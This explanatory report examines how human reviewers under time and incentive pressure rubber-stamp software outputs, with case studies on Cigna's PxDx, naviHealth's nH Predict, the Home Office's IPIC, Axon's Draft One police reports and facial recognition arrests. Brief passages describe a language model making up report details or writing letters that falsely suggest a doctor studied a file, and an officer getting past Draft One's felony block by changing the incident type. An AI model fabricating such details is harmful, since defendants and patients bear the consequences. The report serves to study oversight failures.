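A missed error takes up the reviewer's time later, for example in correcting the record, answering the complaint or sitting through an awkward meeting. If that comes to 100 minutes, with the same 3% and one half as before, the left-hand side is 0.03 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.5 minutes, so a check saves the reviewer time only if it takes less than a minute and a half. Even this overstates the value of short checks, because they find fewer errors. If a one-minute glance finds only a tenth of the errors, it saves 0.3 minutes, which is less time than it takes.

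A full review takes 14 minutes longer than a quick acceptance. The extra time would be worthwhile for the reviewer only if a missed error would take up about 930 minutes of their time, more than two working days.

This calculation counts only the reviewer's losses. Suppose a wrong output does harm equivalent to 5,000 minutes, nearly all of it to a patient or claimant, and the reviewer bears a fiftieth of that, which is the 100 minutes above. Counting everyone's losses, a full review is worth 0.03 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 75 minutes, about five times the time it takes, but the reviewer still has good reason to skip it. A better AI weakens the reviewer's incentive further, since at an error rate of 1% the limit on worthwhile checking time drops from 1.5 minutes to half a minute. Few people do this calculation, but they learn roughly the same thing from experience, as did the developers who stopped reading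 permission prompts.

Penalising reviewers more heavily for missed errors may not make them check better. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) compared people making AI-assisted decisions under low and raised stakes, and measured how often they took good advice and how often they stood by their own judgement when the AI was wrong. Neither measure differed significantly between the two groups, and both groups leaned towards the AI even when it was wrong. People with raised stakes deliberated for longer but tended, if anything, to defer more to wrong advice.

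Longer deliberation was generally associated with better resistance to wrong advice, but also with more rejection of good advice. The benefit seemed to weaken when the stakes were higher, perhaps because nervous people look for reassurance and the AI's answer is the nearest source of it. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, so this effect is possible but not yet established. Still, it suggests that penalties increase the time people spend checking without necessarily improving the chance that a check finds the error, and the formula depends on both.

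### When only disagreement needs a reason

Software can encourage reviewers to accept outputs even when they have no speed target. A common design lets the reviewer accept an output with one click but requires a written explanation for rejecting it.

If explaining a rejection takes 20 minutes, this hardly affects the decision to check, because few cases end in a rejection. The value of a check falls from 1.5 minutes to 0.03 × 0.5 × (100 − 20) = 1.2. The explanation matters much more once the reviewer has looked and has doubts. Accepting a wrong output still loses 100 minutes, while rejecting any output now takes 20, so a rejection is worthwhile only if the reviewer thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the AI is wrong. (Counting the trouble that a mistaken rejection can cause would raise this threshold.) Reviewers will still reject obvious errors, but they will accept outputs that they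 only vaguely suspect, which are the ones on which the employer most wants a second opinion.

The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches migrants' records and recommends which case an official should act on next and how. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about it under freedom of information law. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Given "punishing targets and casework backlogs", the group asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

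The Home Office disputes much of this. Its reply appears in ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information. The department says that IPIC is rule-based, was not trained on data and only makes recommendations. It says staff "are encouraged to reject" a recommendation if they think the action is inappropriate, and have no targets for how many they accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation has no automatic effect, because an official still has to enter the action in the main casework system.

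That last detail weakens Privacy International's argument. If accepting a recommendation means making an entry in a second system and rejecting it means writing a sentence of explanation, it isn't clear which is less work. The denial about targets weakens the argument less, because an official with no target for accepting recommendations but a hundred cases to clear by Friday would still take whichever route was quicker. The Home Office also tests a random sample of data or rules every year, which could find a bad rule but wouldn't show whether officials notice a bad recommendation.

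The Home Office and Privacy International also disagree about which decisions IPIC is used for. The Home Office told the regulator that it doesn't use IPIC for decisions on applications to enter or stay, on removal directions or on immigration bail. Privacy International points to training materials that mention EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and deportations. The regulator accepted the Home Office's account, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold parts of the documents, not on how carefully officials review cases.

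Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* raised that second question with the same regulator in August 2025. It argues that "design nudges" and unclear guidance leave so little human involvement that some decisions may be solely automated, in breach of Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. In a statement Privacy International published about the complaint, a representative of affected migrants reports that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. But the procedure allows this, so the lack of reasons doesn't show whether an official read the file.

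There can be a good motive for requiring more paperwork to disagree than to agree. The people who maintain the rules can learn where the rules are failing from the reasons given for rejections, but they would learn nothing from thousands of entries reading "agreed". A system can collect those reasons and still let people disagree in seconds, for instance by offering a short list to choose from.

### Experiments on time pressure

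The arithmetic depends on people accepting more of the AI's output when they are short of time. Experiments mostly support this, though the effect is modest and not always harmful.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in pathology, where specialists examine tissue for signs of disease. The experiment measured how far each person moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The 28 participants in the comparison averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. If time pressure had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Participants relied on the AI less if they had more experience and, to a smaller extent, if they were more confident in their own decisions.

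A shift of 0.06 is small for one case but could add up over a year of cases. A laboratory deadline differs greatly from a real backlog, so the experiment might understate or overstate the effect. The figure also measures reliance rather than error, and relying more on advice is an improvement when the advice is good.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people judged whether pairs of faces matched, with help from a simulated face recognition system. They followed the system more when they had less time. This helped them because the system was better at the task than they were, and its assistance improved their accuracy most under the greatest time pressure.

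The extra reliance did not make people significantly more likely to accept the system's mistakes, but the system made so few that the experiment had little chance of detecting an increase. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy fell whether or not they were hurried. At every level of time pressure, people with the system's help did worse than the system would have done alone. This casts doubt on the idea that a hurried human reviewer makes a system safer, though a reviewer also has few chances to help when the system makes few mistakes.

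Time pressure can also have the opposite effect. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, summarises an experiment in which people made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. They were more likely to switch to the recommendation when they had more time. In another experiment, people saw the recommendation first and were less likely to depart from it under pressure. Pressure may make people stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. The pathology result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because people under pressure moved further from their own estimates towards the AI's answer.

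If the explanation is at least partly right, the order of steps in a procedure matters. A draft medical note or a recommended immigration action normally reaches the reviewer before they have formed a view, so time pressure should push them towards accepting it. Asking for the reviewer's judgement first would reverse that effect but take more time. In a third experiment in the same summary, people under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's recommendation came before their own decision. An employer focused on speed will prefer that order, and on this evidence it may lose little accuracy as long as the AI is usually right, although the risk is concentrated in the cases where the AI is wrong.

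### More work without a target

So far, a manager has set the number of cases. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan, of the Haas business school at Berkeley, found that staff with AI tools may raise that number themselves. For eight months they studied a US technology company with 200 employees who had broad access to generative AI. Ye regularly watched people work on site and sat in on meetings, and the pair conducted more than 40 interviews in which employees described their workflows and what had changed. Ye explained the results in an interview with Laura Counts for the school.

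Employees took on tasks that colleagues used to do or that nobody would have attempted before. They worked during what used to be breaks, sending a prompt over lunch or in the evening when an idea came to them. They also ran AI processes in the background while they reviewed code or attended meetings. Often nobody had asked them to do this. At the time, people described momentum and feeling able to do more, but looking back over a longer period, some described being busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

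Ye describes a cycle that could follow, in which AI lets people produce more, managers and colleagues come to expect the higher output, and this pushes people to take on still more. In the 420-minute day, a person who drafts twice as much with AI also has twice as much to check, without having twice the time to check it. People can make up the difference for a while by working through lunch breaks and evenings. Ye warns that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement and lead to more errors.

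The evidence for the warning about errors is weaker than the evidence for how the work grew. Observation and interviews are good for learning why someone sent a prompt at nine in the evening, but measuring whether that person's error rate rose would require comparing finished work, ideally with work from a similar company without the tools. The study also covers only one firm, in an industry where enthusiasm for AI is unusually high, and the research was still in progress when Ye and Ranganathan described it. Staff in a claims office who have a fixed queue and cannot take on new tasks of their own might see little of this widening, though their managers could still assign them twice as many claims.

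Ye and Ranganathan propose an "AI practice" that includes a short pause before a major decision, in which someone has to raise a counterargument; holding non-urgent AI output so that people can handle it in batches; and protected time for talking to colleagues. These are sensible ways to slow people down at the right moments. But pausing takes time that staff could spend closing cases, so as long as their employer rewards closed cases, they have the same reason to skip the pause as to skip the check.

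## Health insurers: fast denials and the duty to review each claim

Many American states require a health insurer to have one of its own doctors, known as a medical director, review a claim before refusing it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, which investigated the insurer Cigna with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that they expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use medical expertise. Nurses or software can approve a claim without a doctor's review.

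Former executives estimated that properly reviewing a claim and refusing it costs a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to find it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them.

### How PxDx refuses a claim

PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, is a program that made small refusals cheap. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, developed it with his team. By ProPublica's account it works like this:

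1. A patient has a test, and the clinic sends Cigna a claim that gives the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. The program looks up the procedure on a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it.
3. If the diagnosis is on the list, the program pays.
4. If it isn't, the program flags the claim and sends it to a medical director, who signs refusals in batches.
5. The patient gets a letter with the doctor's name on it, and can appeal.

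Former employees said that the medical directors saw no patient records, and Muney agreed that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 claims in ten seconds. Cigna can later name the doctor who refused a claim. But if these accounts are right, it can't show what evidence the doctor weighed or give reasons specific to the patient, so the decision isn't defensible in the sense used here.

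In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. In a company presentation that year, officials estimated that adding the test to the list would let Cigna refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars, refusing those claims would have saved money only if doctors skipped the review.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and in 2021 a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and decided the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

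### What an average of 1.2 seconds can show

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. They could have reviewed only a small share of these claims carefully. If a careful review takes five minutes, 100 hours is enough for 1,200 reviews, or 0.4% of the claims, and only if the doctors spent no time on the rest.

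The average can't show how many of the refusals were wrong. The list includes chemical peels, and a doctor who read the files might have refused many of those claims too. The average also leaves out the claims that PxDx paid and any care that went into writing the list.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. In July 2023 it published a longer reply, which Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* summarises. Cigna said that it uses PxDx for about 50 common, low-cost services and refuses less than 1% of its claims this way. It also said that patients have already had their treatment, that most pay nothing extra after a refusal, and that doctors have no incentive to deny claims. According to Cigna,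 a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, receiving no more than 50 at a time. But at the reported average, a batch of 50 takes one minute, which is hard to reconcile with individual review.

Cigna also said that PxDx involves no AI or algorithms, and again denied in a court filing that it is an "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). Most programmers would call a fixed lookup like PxDx an algorithm, but Cigna is right that it doesn't learn from data. AI can be used in the same way, with the software proposing refusals and the person whose review the law requires accepting them in bulk.

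A list is in some ways safer than a model trained on past claims. Someone at Cigna could read the list, notice a missing diagnosis and add it, which would correct the handling of every later claim. The model has no such list to read. A language model could also write a refusal that mentions the patient's symptoms and history, as if a doctor had studied the file. Such a letter might raise less suspicion, since Van Terheyden became suspicious partly because his was so vague.

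### Four minutes for a prior authorisation

PxDx deals with bills for treatment that has already happened. For expensive care, insurers often require approval in advance, called prior authorisation. At Cigna, nurses looked at these requests first and sent doctors the ones they were unsure about or thought the company should refuse. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) examines the monthly dashboards Cigna used to track the doctors who made the final decision.

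More than 70 doctors received the spreadsheet and could compare their output with their colleagues'. In early 2022 it listed a handle time of four minutes for a prior authorisation, four and a half for a hospital discharge decision and two to five for most drug requests. Cigna said these were its doctors' average times, but Debby Day, a medical director there since 2005, understood them as limits.

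The dashboard also gave each doctor a score. The reporters multiplied the number of cases of each type a doctor handled by the handle time for that type, divided the total by the hours worked, and got the same score as Cigna for 87% of the doctors. By that formula, a doctor who works 420 minutes scores 100% by deciding 105 prior authorisations. In October 2020 Cigna put Day on a performance plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job. At the 2022 handle times, a score of 70% would require about 74 prior authorisations in a 420-minute day, at under six minutes each.

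Day was slow because she read the files, and she found mistakes. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. People wrote these drafts, but the drafts served the same purpose as an AI recommendation. Day asked how Cigna measured quality and how often appeals overturned its doctors' decisions, but said nobody would tell her. So the dashboard measured speed but not care, and Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect care to suffer as a result.

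Cigna and two of its former doctors disagree about whether hurrying leads to refusals. Day and another former medical director said that refusing was quicker, because the nurse had already written the wording and the doctor only had to paste it in. They called this "click and close". Cigna said it had never heard the term and that approving everything would be far quicker, since a refusal can involve more clinical data, a letter and a call to the patient's doctor. Approval may be quicker for requests in general, but the nurses had already approved the easy ones. To approve a request that a nurse wants to refuse, a doctor has to work out why the nurse is wrong.

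They also disagree about pay. In a 2019 email, Day's manager wrote that transaction volume, a figure much like the score, was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna says its doctors' pay is not tied to "denials or their handle time". Both statements could be literally true, because transaction volume measures neither denials nor handle time, but a doctor who wanted a bonus would still have had reason to hurry.

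Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said it forbids doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation. It said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing. It also said the reporters' copy was inaccurate, but wouldn't say how. Cigna said it was "reassessing" its use of the dashboard because it had caused confusion.

### naviHealth and the 1% target

At naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, managers tied a staff target directly to a computer model's forecast. The company manages the care older patients receive after leaving hospital, often in nursing homes. Its clients are insurers that sell Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. naviHealth's model, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients to forecast how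 long they will need to stay.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing, describes the official design. About 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses or therapists, follow the patients. They can approve more days of care but can't refuse them. If they have doubts, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who decides it under Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict".

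Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set a target for each coordinator. The combined length of their patients' stays had to be within 3% of nH Predict's forecast in 2022, and within 1% in 2023. If ten patients have forecasts of 17 days each, 3% is about five extra days in total and 1% is less than two, so one patient who needs another week would exceed either limit unless others left early.

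Many coordinators would also miss the target by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasts average 17 days and are correct on average, and that actual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of 8 days. A coordinator with 100 patients would overshoot by more than 1% about four times in ten, even if no patient stayed longer than necessary. A company with many thousands of patients could meet the same target without putting any pressure on staff.

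The documents show that the target existed, but the evidence of how managers enforced it comes from three former case managers. They said that missing it exposed them to discipline and that the company refused most of their requests for longer stays. One of them, Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet its goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. UnitedHealth said it was "false" that the company gives staff incentives to use a tool to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was one of several measures, that supervisors looked for the reasons when staff missed it, and that supervisors didn't apply it to individual patients.

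naviHealth was also addressing a real problem, since nursing homes had for decades earned more by keeping patients longer than necessary. A forecast is a reasonable way to spot such stays, but a 1% margin leaves a coordinator little room to act on anything the model doesn't know.

Even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate, nH Predict can influence refusals without any medical director seeing its forecast. The company says that coordinators use the forecast to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. The coordinator then gathers the records and decides whether to refer the case. Because coordinators have targets to meet, those targets could influence the files a medical director receives, even if the director applies Medicare's criteria conscientiously to each one.

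A case from 2019, when naviHealth had other owners and was working for another insurer, doesn't fit the official design at all. nH Predict forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer met the criteria. The insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

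### Faster reviews and more refusals

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on company data. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, refused 8.7% of prior authorisation requests for care after a hospital stay. In 2022 it refused 22.7%. Over the same period, its refusal rate for nursing homes rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, while its rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

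These figures mostly concern requests to approve care in advance, while the 1% target was about how long patients stayed, yet people often cite the figures as evidence against nH Predict. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation. However, the subcommittee found a 2022 presentation in which a coordinator runs the model to choose a placement for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare replied that the document was wrong if it suggested that nH Predict decided admissions.

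The subcommittee's evidence on another UnitedHealthcare tool relates more directly to speed. Committee minutes from April 2021 record that early tests of an "auto authorization model" had produced "faster handle times" and more refusals. According to the minutes, the company had validated the increase by finding evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The company may well be right, but a fair test would also look for evidence in favour of approval that the faster reviewers had missed, and there is no sign of such a search in the passages the subcommittee quotes.

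### Why appeals reveal few errors

Appeals are meant to catch wrong denials, but in one document Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000. The sums involved are small, and a former executive said insurers know that many patients will complain but pay.

In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) cites a reversal rate of over 80% for appealed prior authorisation refusals. UnitedHealth denies that this is true of its own refusals and says the figure appears to cover the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If an insurer refuses 10,000 requests,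 500 people appeal and 400 win, then at least 4% of the refusals were wrong. The share would be 80% if the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases. The appeals alone can't show which figure is closer to the true share.

In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group met to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to correct bad denials before sending them. It could also approve claims more readily for patients likely to appeal, which would lower the reversal rate without improving the reviews.

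### The lawsuits up to December 2026

Members of both insurers sued in 2023. In the California case against Cigna, the plaintiffs allege in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to refuse thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 the judge narrowed the case. He accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Patients can't easily tell from a denial letter how an insurer reached its decision, so some will sue over a process that wasn't used on their claims.

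A fourth plaintiff left in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

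In the Minnesota case against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that forecasts from nH Predict dictated coverage and that the company disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from them. UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make claim decisions. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for a review they didn't get.

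UnitedHealth argued that its performance measures for care coordinators were irrelevant because coordinators can't refuse anything. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed in its *Order* (2026) and required the company to produce documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care. The company can keep the model's source code private. The documents could show whether the former case managers' accounts apply more widely. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to apply for class status and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. On the current timetables, neither court is likely to rule on the main allegations before 2027.

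### Laws about the signature

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its program isn't an algorithm. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional, not software, may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

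A doctor who signs a batch of medical refusals without opening a file would break this rule. But California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, so doctors who did this were arguably breaking the rules before SB 1120. The law also doesn't cover nH Predict's main use, in Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans.

Since 2024, federal rules have allowed Medicare Advantage insurers to refuse care in a nursing home only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. Guidance issued in February 2024 added that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage. Some states have gone further than California in some respects. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making a refusal, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director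 to review each refusal made on medical grounds individually, without relying solely on someone else's recommendation.

These rules all govern who decides and what that person must consider. None sets a minimum review time or stops an insurer from scoring its doctors on cases per hour. A federal rule for many employer health plans comes closer, because it forbids basing a reviewer's pay or promotion on how likely that person is to support denials. But a target based only on speed would comply, because it would count approvals and denials alike, as Cigna's score did. UnitedHealth has offered documents to the Minnesota court to show that its medical directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

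In 2024 the Senate subcommittee warned that doctors and nurses may feel pressure to rubber-stamp a model's recommendations, even where the software can only approve. It asked Medicare to make insurers' internal oversight committees guard against this. In July 2026 the subcommittee was still pressing UnitedHealthcare, this time over new inspector general reports on refusals of care after hospital stays (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). SB 1120 lets California's regulators inspect the software, but it doesn't mention the scorecards of the doctors who sign the decisions.

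## Police, immigration offices and courts: decisions without a usable record

The letter that refused Van Terheyden's blood test included a doctor's name but no record of what the doctor had read. Police reports, arrest warrants, visa refusals and legal briefs can lack a similar record. Somebody signs them, but when a defendant or a judge asks months later how much came from software and who checked it, there may be no way to find out.

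### Police reports that start as an AI draft

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, writes the first version of a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera, without using the video. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative and leaves bracketed gaps for details nobody said aloud. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, fill the gaps, and type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and would testify to its accuracy.

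In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that wants police to stop using such tools, reported, based on Axon's manuals and public records, that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. When an officer pasted the text into another system and closed the browser window, the draft disappeared. A log recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not whether the officer had changed anything in between.

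EFF gives an example of an error that this could hide. A suspect says "yeah" while an officer is talking, meaning only "I'm listening", and the report presents it as agreement or even a confession. The recording may well show what the suspect said, but it can't show whether the officer wrote that sentence or the software wrote it and the officer missed it. By the time of a trial, the officer may honestly not remember. A supervisor also can't find out whether the software makes the same mistake in other officers' reports.

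Some departments couldn't list the reports that AI had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because each ended with a disclosure containing the words "Draft One". Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request until Axon, which had been tracking the reports internally, exported the data for them.

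An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that the company had deliberately chosen not to store Draft One's drafts, to spare police and prosecutors extra "disclosure headaches". The defence can ask for a stored draft. Axon also told Ars Technica that Draft One mirrors the way police have long worked, with only the final, approved report saved (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*).

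That comparison has some merit, since nobody expects an officer with a word processor to keep every draft. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike an officer's own drafts, combines the officer's writing with AI-generated text. EFF seems right, because a defence lawyer can ask an officer why they changed their wording, but nobody can cross-examine the model, so its draft is the only evidence of what it contributed.

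EFF's findings are now partly out of date. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), departments can run a report of all Draft One use and, since December 2025, can keep the original draft. The retention setting is off by default and saves only the first version, not the officer's intermediate edits. Still, anyone who has the first draft and the final report can compare them.

The comparison can't always show where a detail came from, though. Before the software generates a draft, officers can dictate or type extra details for it to include. Axon records that an officer supplied notes but doesn't store the notes themselves. If a first draft says the suspect reached towards his waistband and nobody mentions this on the recording, the saved draft doesn't show whether the officer saw it and typed it in or the model made it up.

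Departments can also switch on settings meant to make officers read the draft. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. An officer can find these by skimming, without comparing the draft with the recording. Another setting requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can pass by shuffling sentences. An officer whose draft is already accurate still has to alter it.

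One of Axon's logs is more useful because it records a workaround, which the software rarely does elsewhere. By default, Draft One won't write reports about felonies or arrests. An officer can get past the block by changing the incident type, but the audit trail shows when someone has tried a blocked category and then changed it.

### Whether the drafts save time

Axon claims that Draft One cuts report-writing time in half, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). Its chief executive has talked of freeing 25% of officers' time, but Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) criticises this claim for leaving out whether the reports get any better. An independent randomised trial at a New Hampshire police department, however, found no reduction in writing time (Adams, Barter and colleagues, *No Man's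 Hand*, 2024). EFF found that some departments reported no real savings, while others were delighted.

Checking a draft against the footage takes time, so the fastest officers may be the ones who check least, as with Cigna's handle times. For that reason, it isn't clear that a department should want the largest time saving.

### California's SB 524 and an arrest in Arizona

California's SB 524 requires police to keep a record of how they use AI to write reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A report written wholly or partly by AI must name the program and state prominently that police used AI. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that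 the facts are true, and the department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. A California Legislature analysis defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by AI". The department must also keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which footage went into it.

The version of Draft One that EFF examined could not have met these rules. When Newsom signed the law, EFF argued that either the product or police practice would have to change. Axon has since added a feature that retains drafts, which its guide links to legislation of this kind, but a department in a state without such a law can leave it off. SB 524 doesn't require anyone to compare the draft with the final report, so the kept drafts will mostly matter when a defence lawyer asks for one.

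Utah passed a law on disclosing AI use in police reports, while prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any narrative written with AI's help, according to EFF's review of 2025.

*Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a drunk-driving suspect after reading a disclosure that the arresting officer had used AI to write the report. One decision doesn't establish a trend or show that the report was wrong. But an officer in that position would be better off with a saved draft and a list of corrections than with a signature alone.

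### Facial recognition leads that became arrests

Facial recognition software compares an image of a face, often from blurry security footage, with a database such as police mugshots, and returns photos of people who look similar. Police policies generally treat a result as a lead, which is a reason to investigate someone but not to arrest them. The policy in St. Louis warns officers that results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

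The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) checked whether police follow such policies. It identified 75 departments that use the software, 40 of which shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 were too thin to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the other 23 departments, 15, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules.

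Nearly two-thirds of the departments with usable records had made at least one such arrest. This figure doesn't measure what share of arrests were made this way. Departments that keep detailed records and hand them to a newspaper may also be unusual. The 17 departments are arguably the worse finding for defensibility, because nobody could tell from their records whether officers had obeyed the policy.

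The Post counted eight people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Police had not checked an alibi in six of the cases and had passed over key evidence in five, according to a summary in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025). An arrest without independent evidence can also be of the right person. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, and one of the people arrested pleaded guilty.

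Christopher Gatlin's case shows how the software's part in an arrest can be left out of the paperwork. In December 2020 two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Months later a detective ran a still from a poor video through facial recognition software, and Gatlin was among the results. A hood and a surgical mask partly covered one attacker's face in the still. Officers then showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and kept saying he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man, but changed his mind after a detective suggested he imagine the men in a stocking cap.

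The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified". He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. The case ended because an officer had filmed the photo lineup on a body camera. A police report mentioned the video, but the assigned prosecutor learned of it only when the officer brought it up in a deposition. The judge watched it in February 2024 and immediately excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

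The lineup depended on the software's match, though it may have looked like separate evidence. The software had picked Gatlin because he resembled the attacker, and a witness who sees the most similar face in a large database among five fillers is quite likely to choose it. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups like this.

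The warning that a lead came from software can get lost between offices. Someone on an email list for police and private investigators ran a bank's photograph of a fraud suspect through facial recognition software and sent back the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank's investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from such software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Detectives compared the photographs themselves, thought they looked alike, and didn't tell the court about the software when they applied for a warrant. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

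Better software wouldn't prevent all of these errors. In Miami, the software correctly matched Jason Vernau to the footage police gave it, but the bank had sent them footage of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and police accused him of cashing a fraudulent one for $36,000. Checking the time stamp on the transaction would have cleared him.

### Wrongful arrests and new rules since 2025

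Yu and Wessler list 14 victims of wrong matches. Their list leaves out Vernau and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested in 2024, so at least 16 wrongful arrests are publicly known. The true number could be much higher. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that police seldom tell defendants about the software. Defendants who don't know about a match can't challenge it, and a wrongful arrest won't reach any list if the case is dismissed without publicity.

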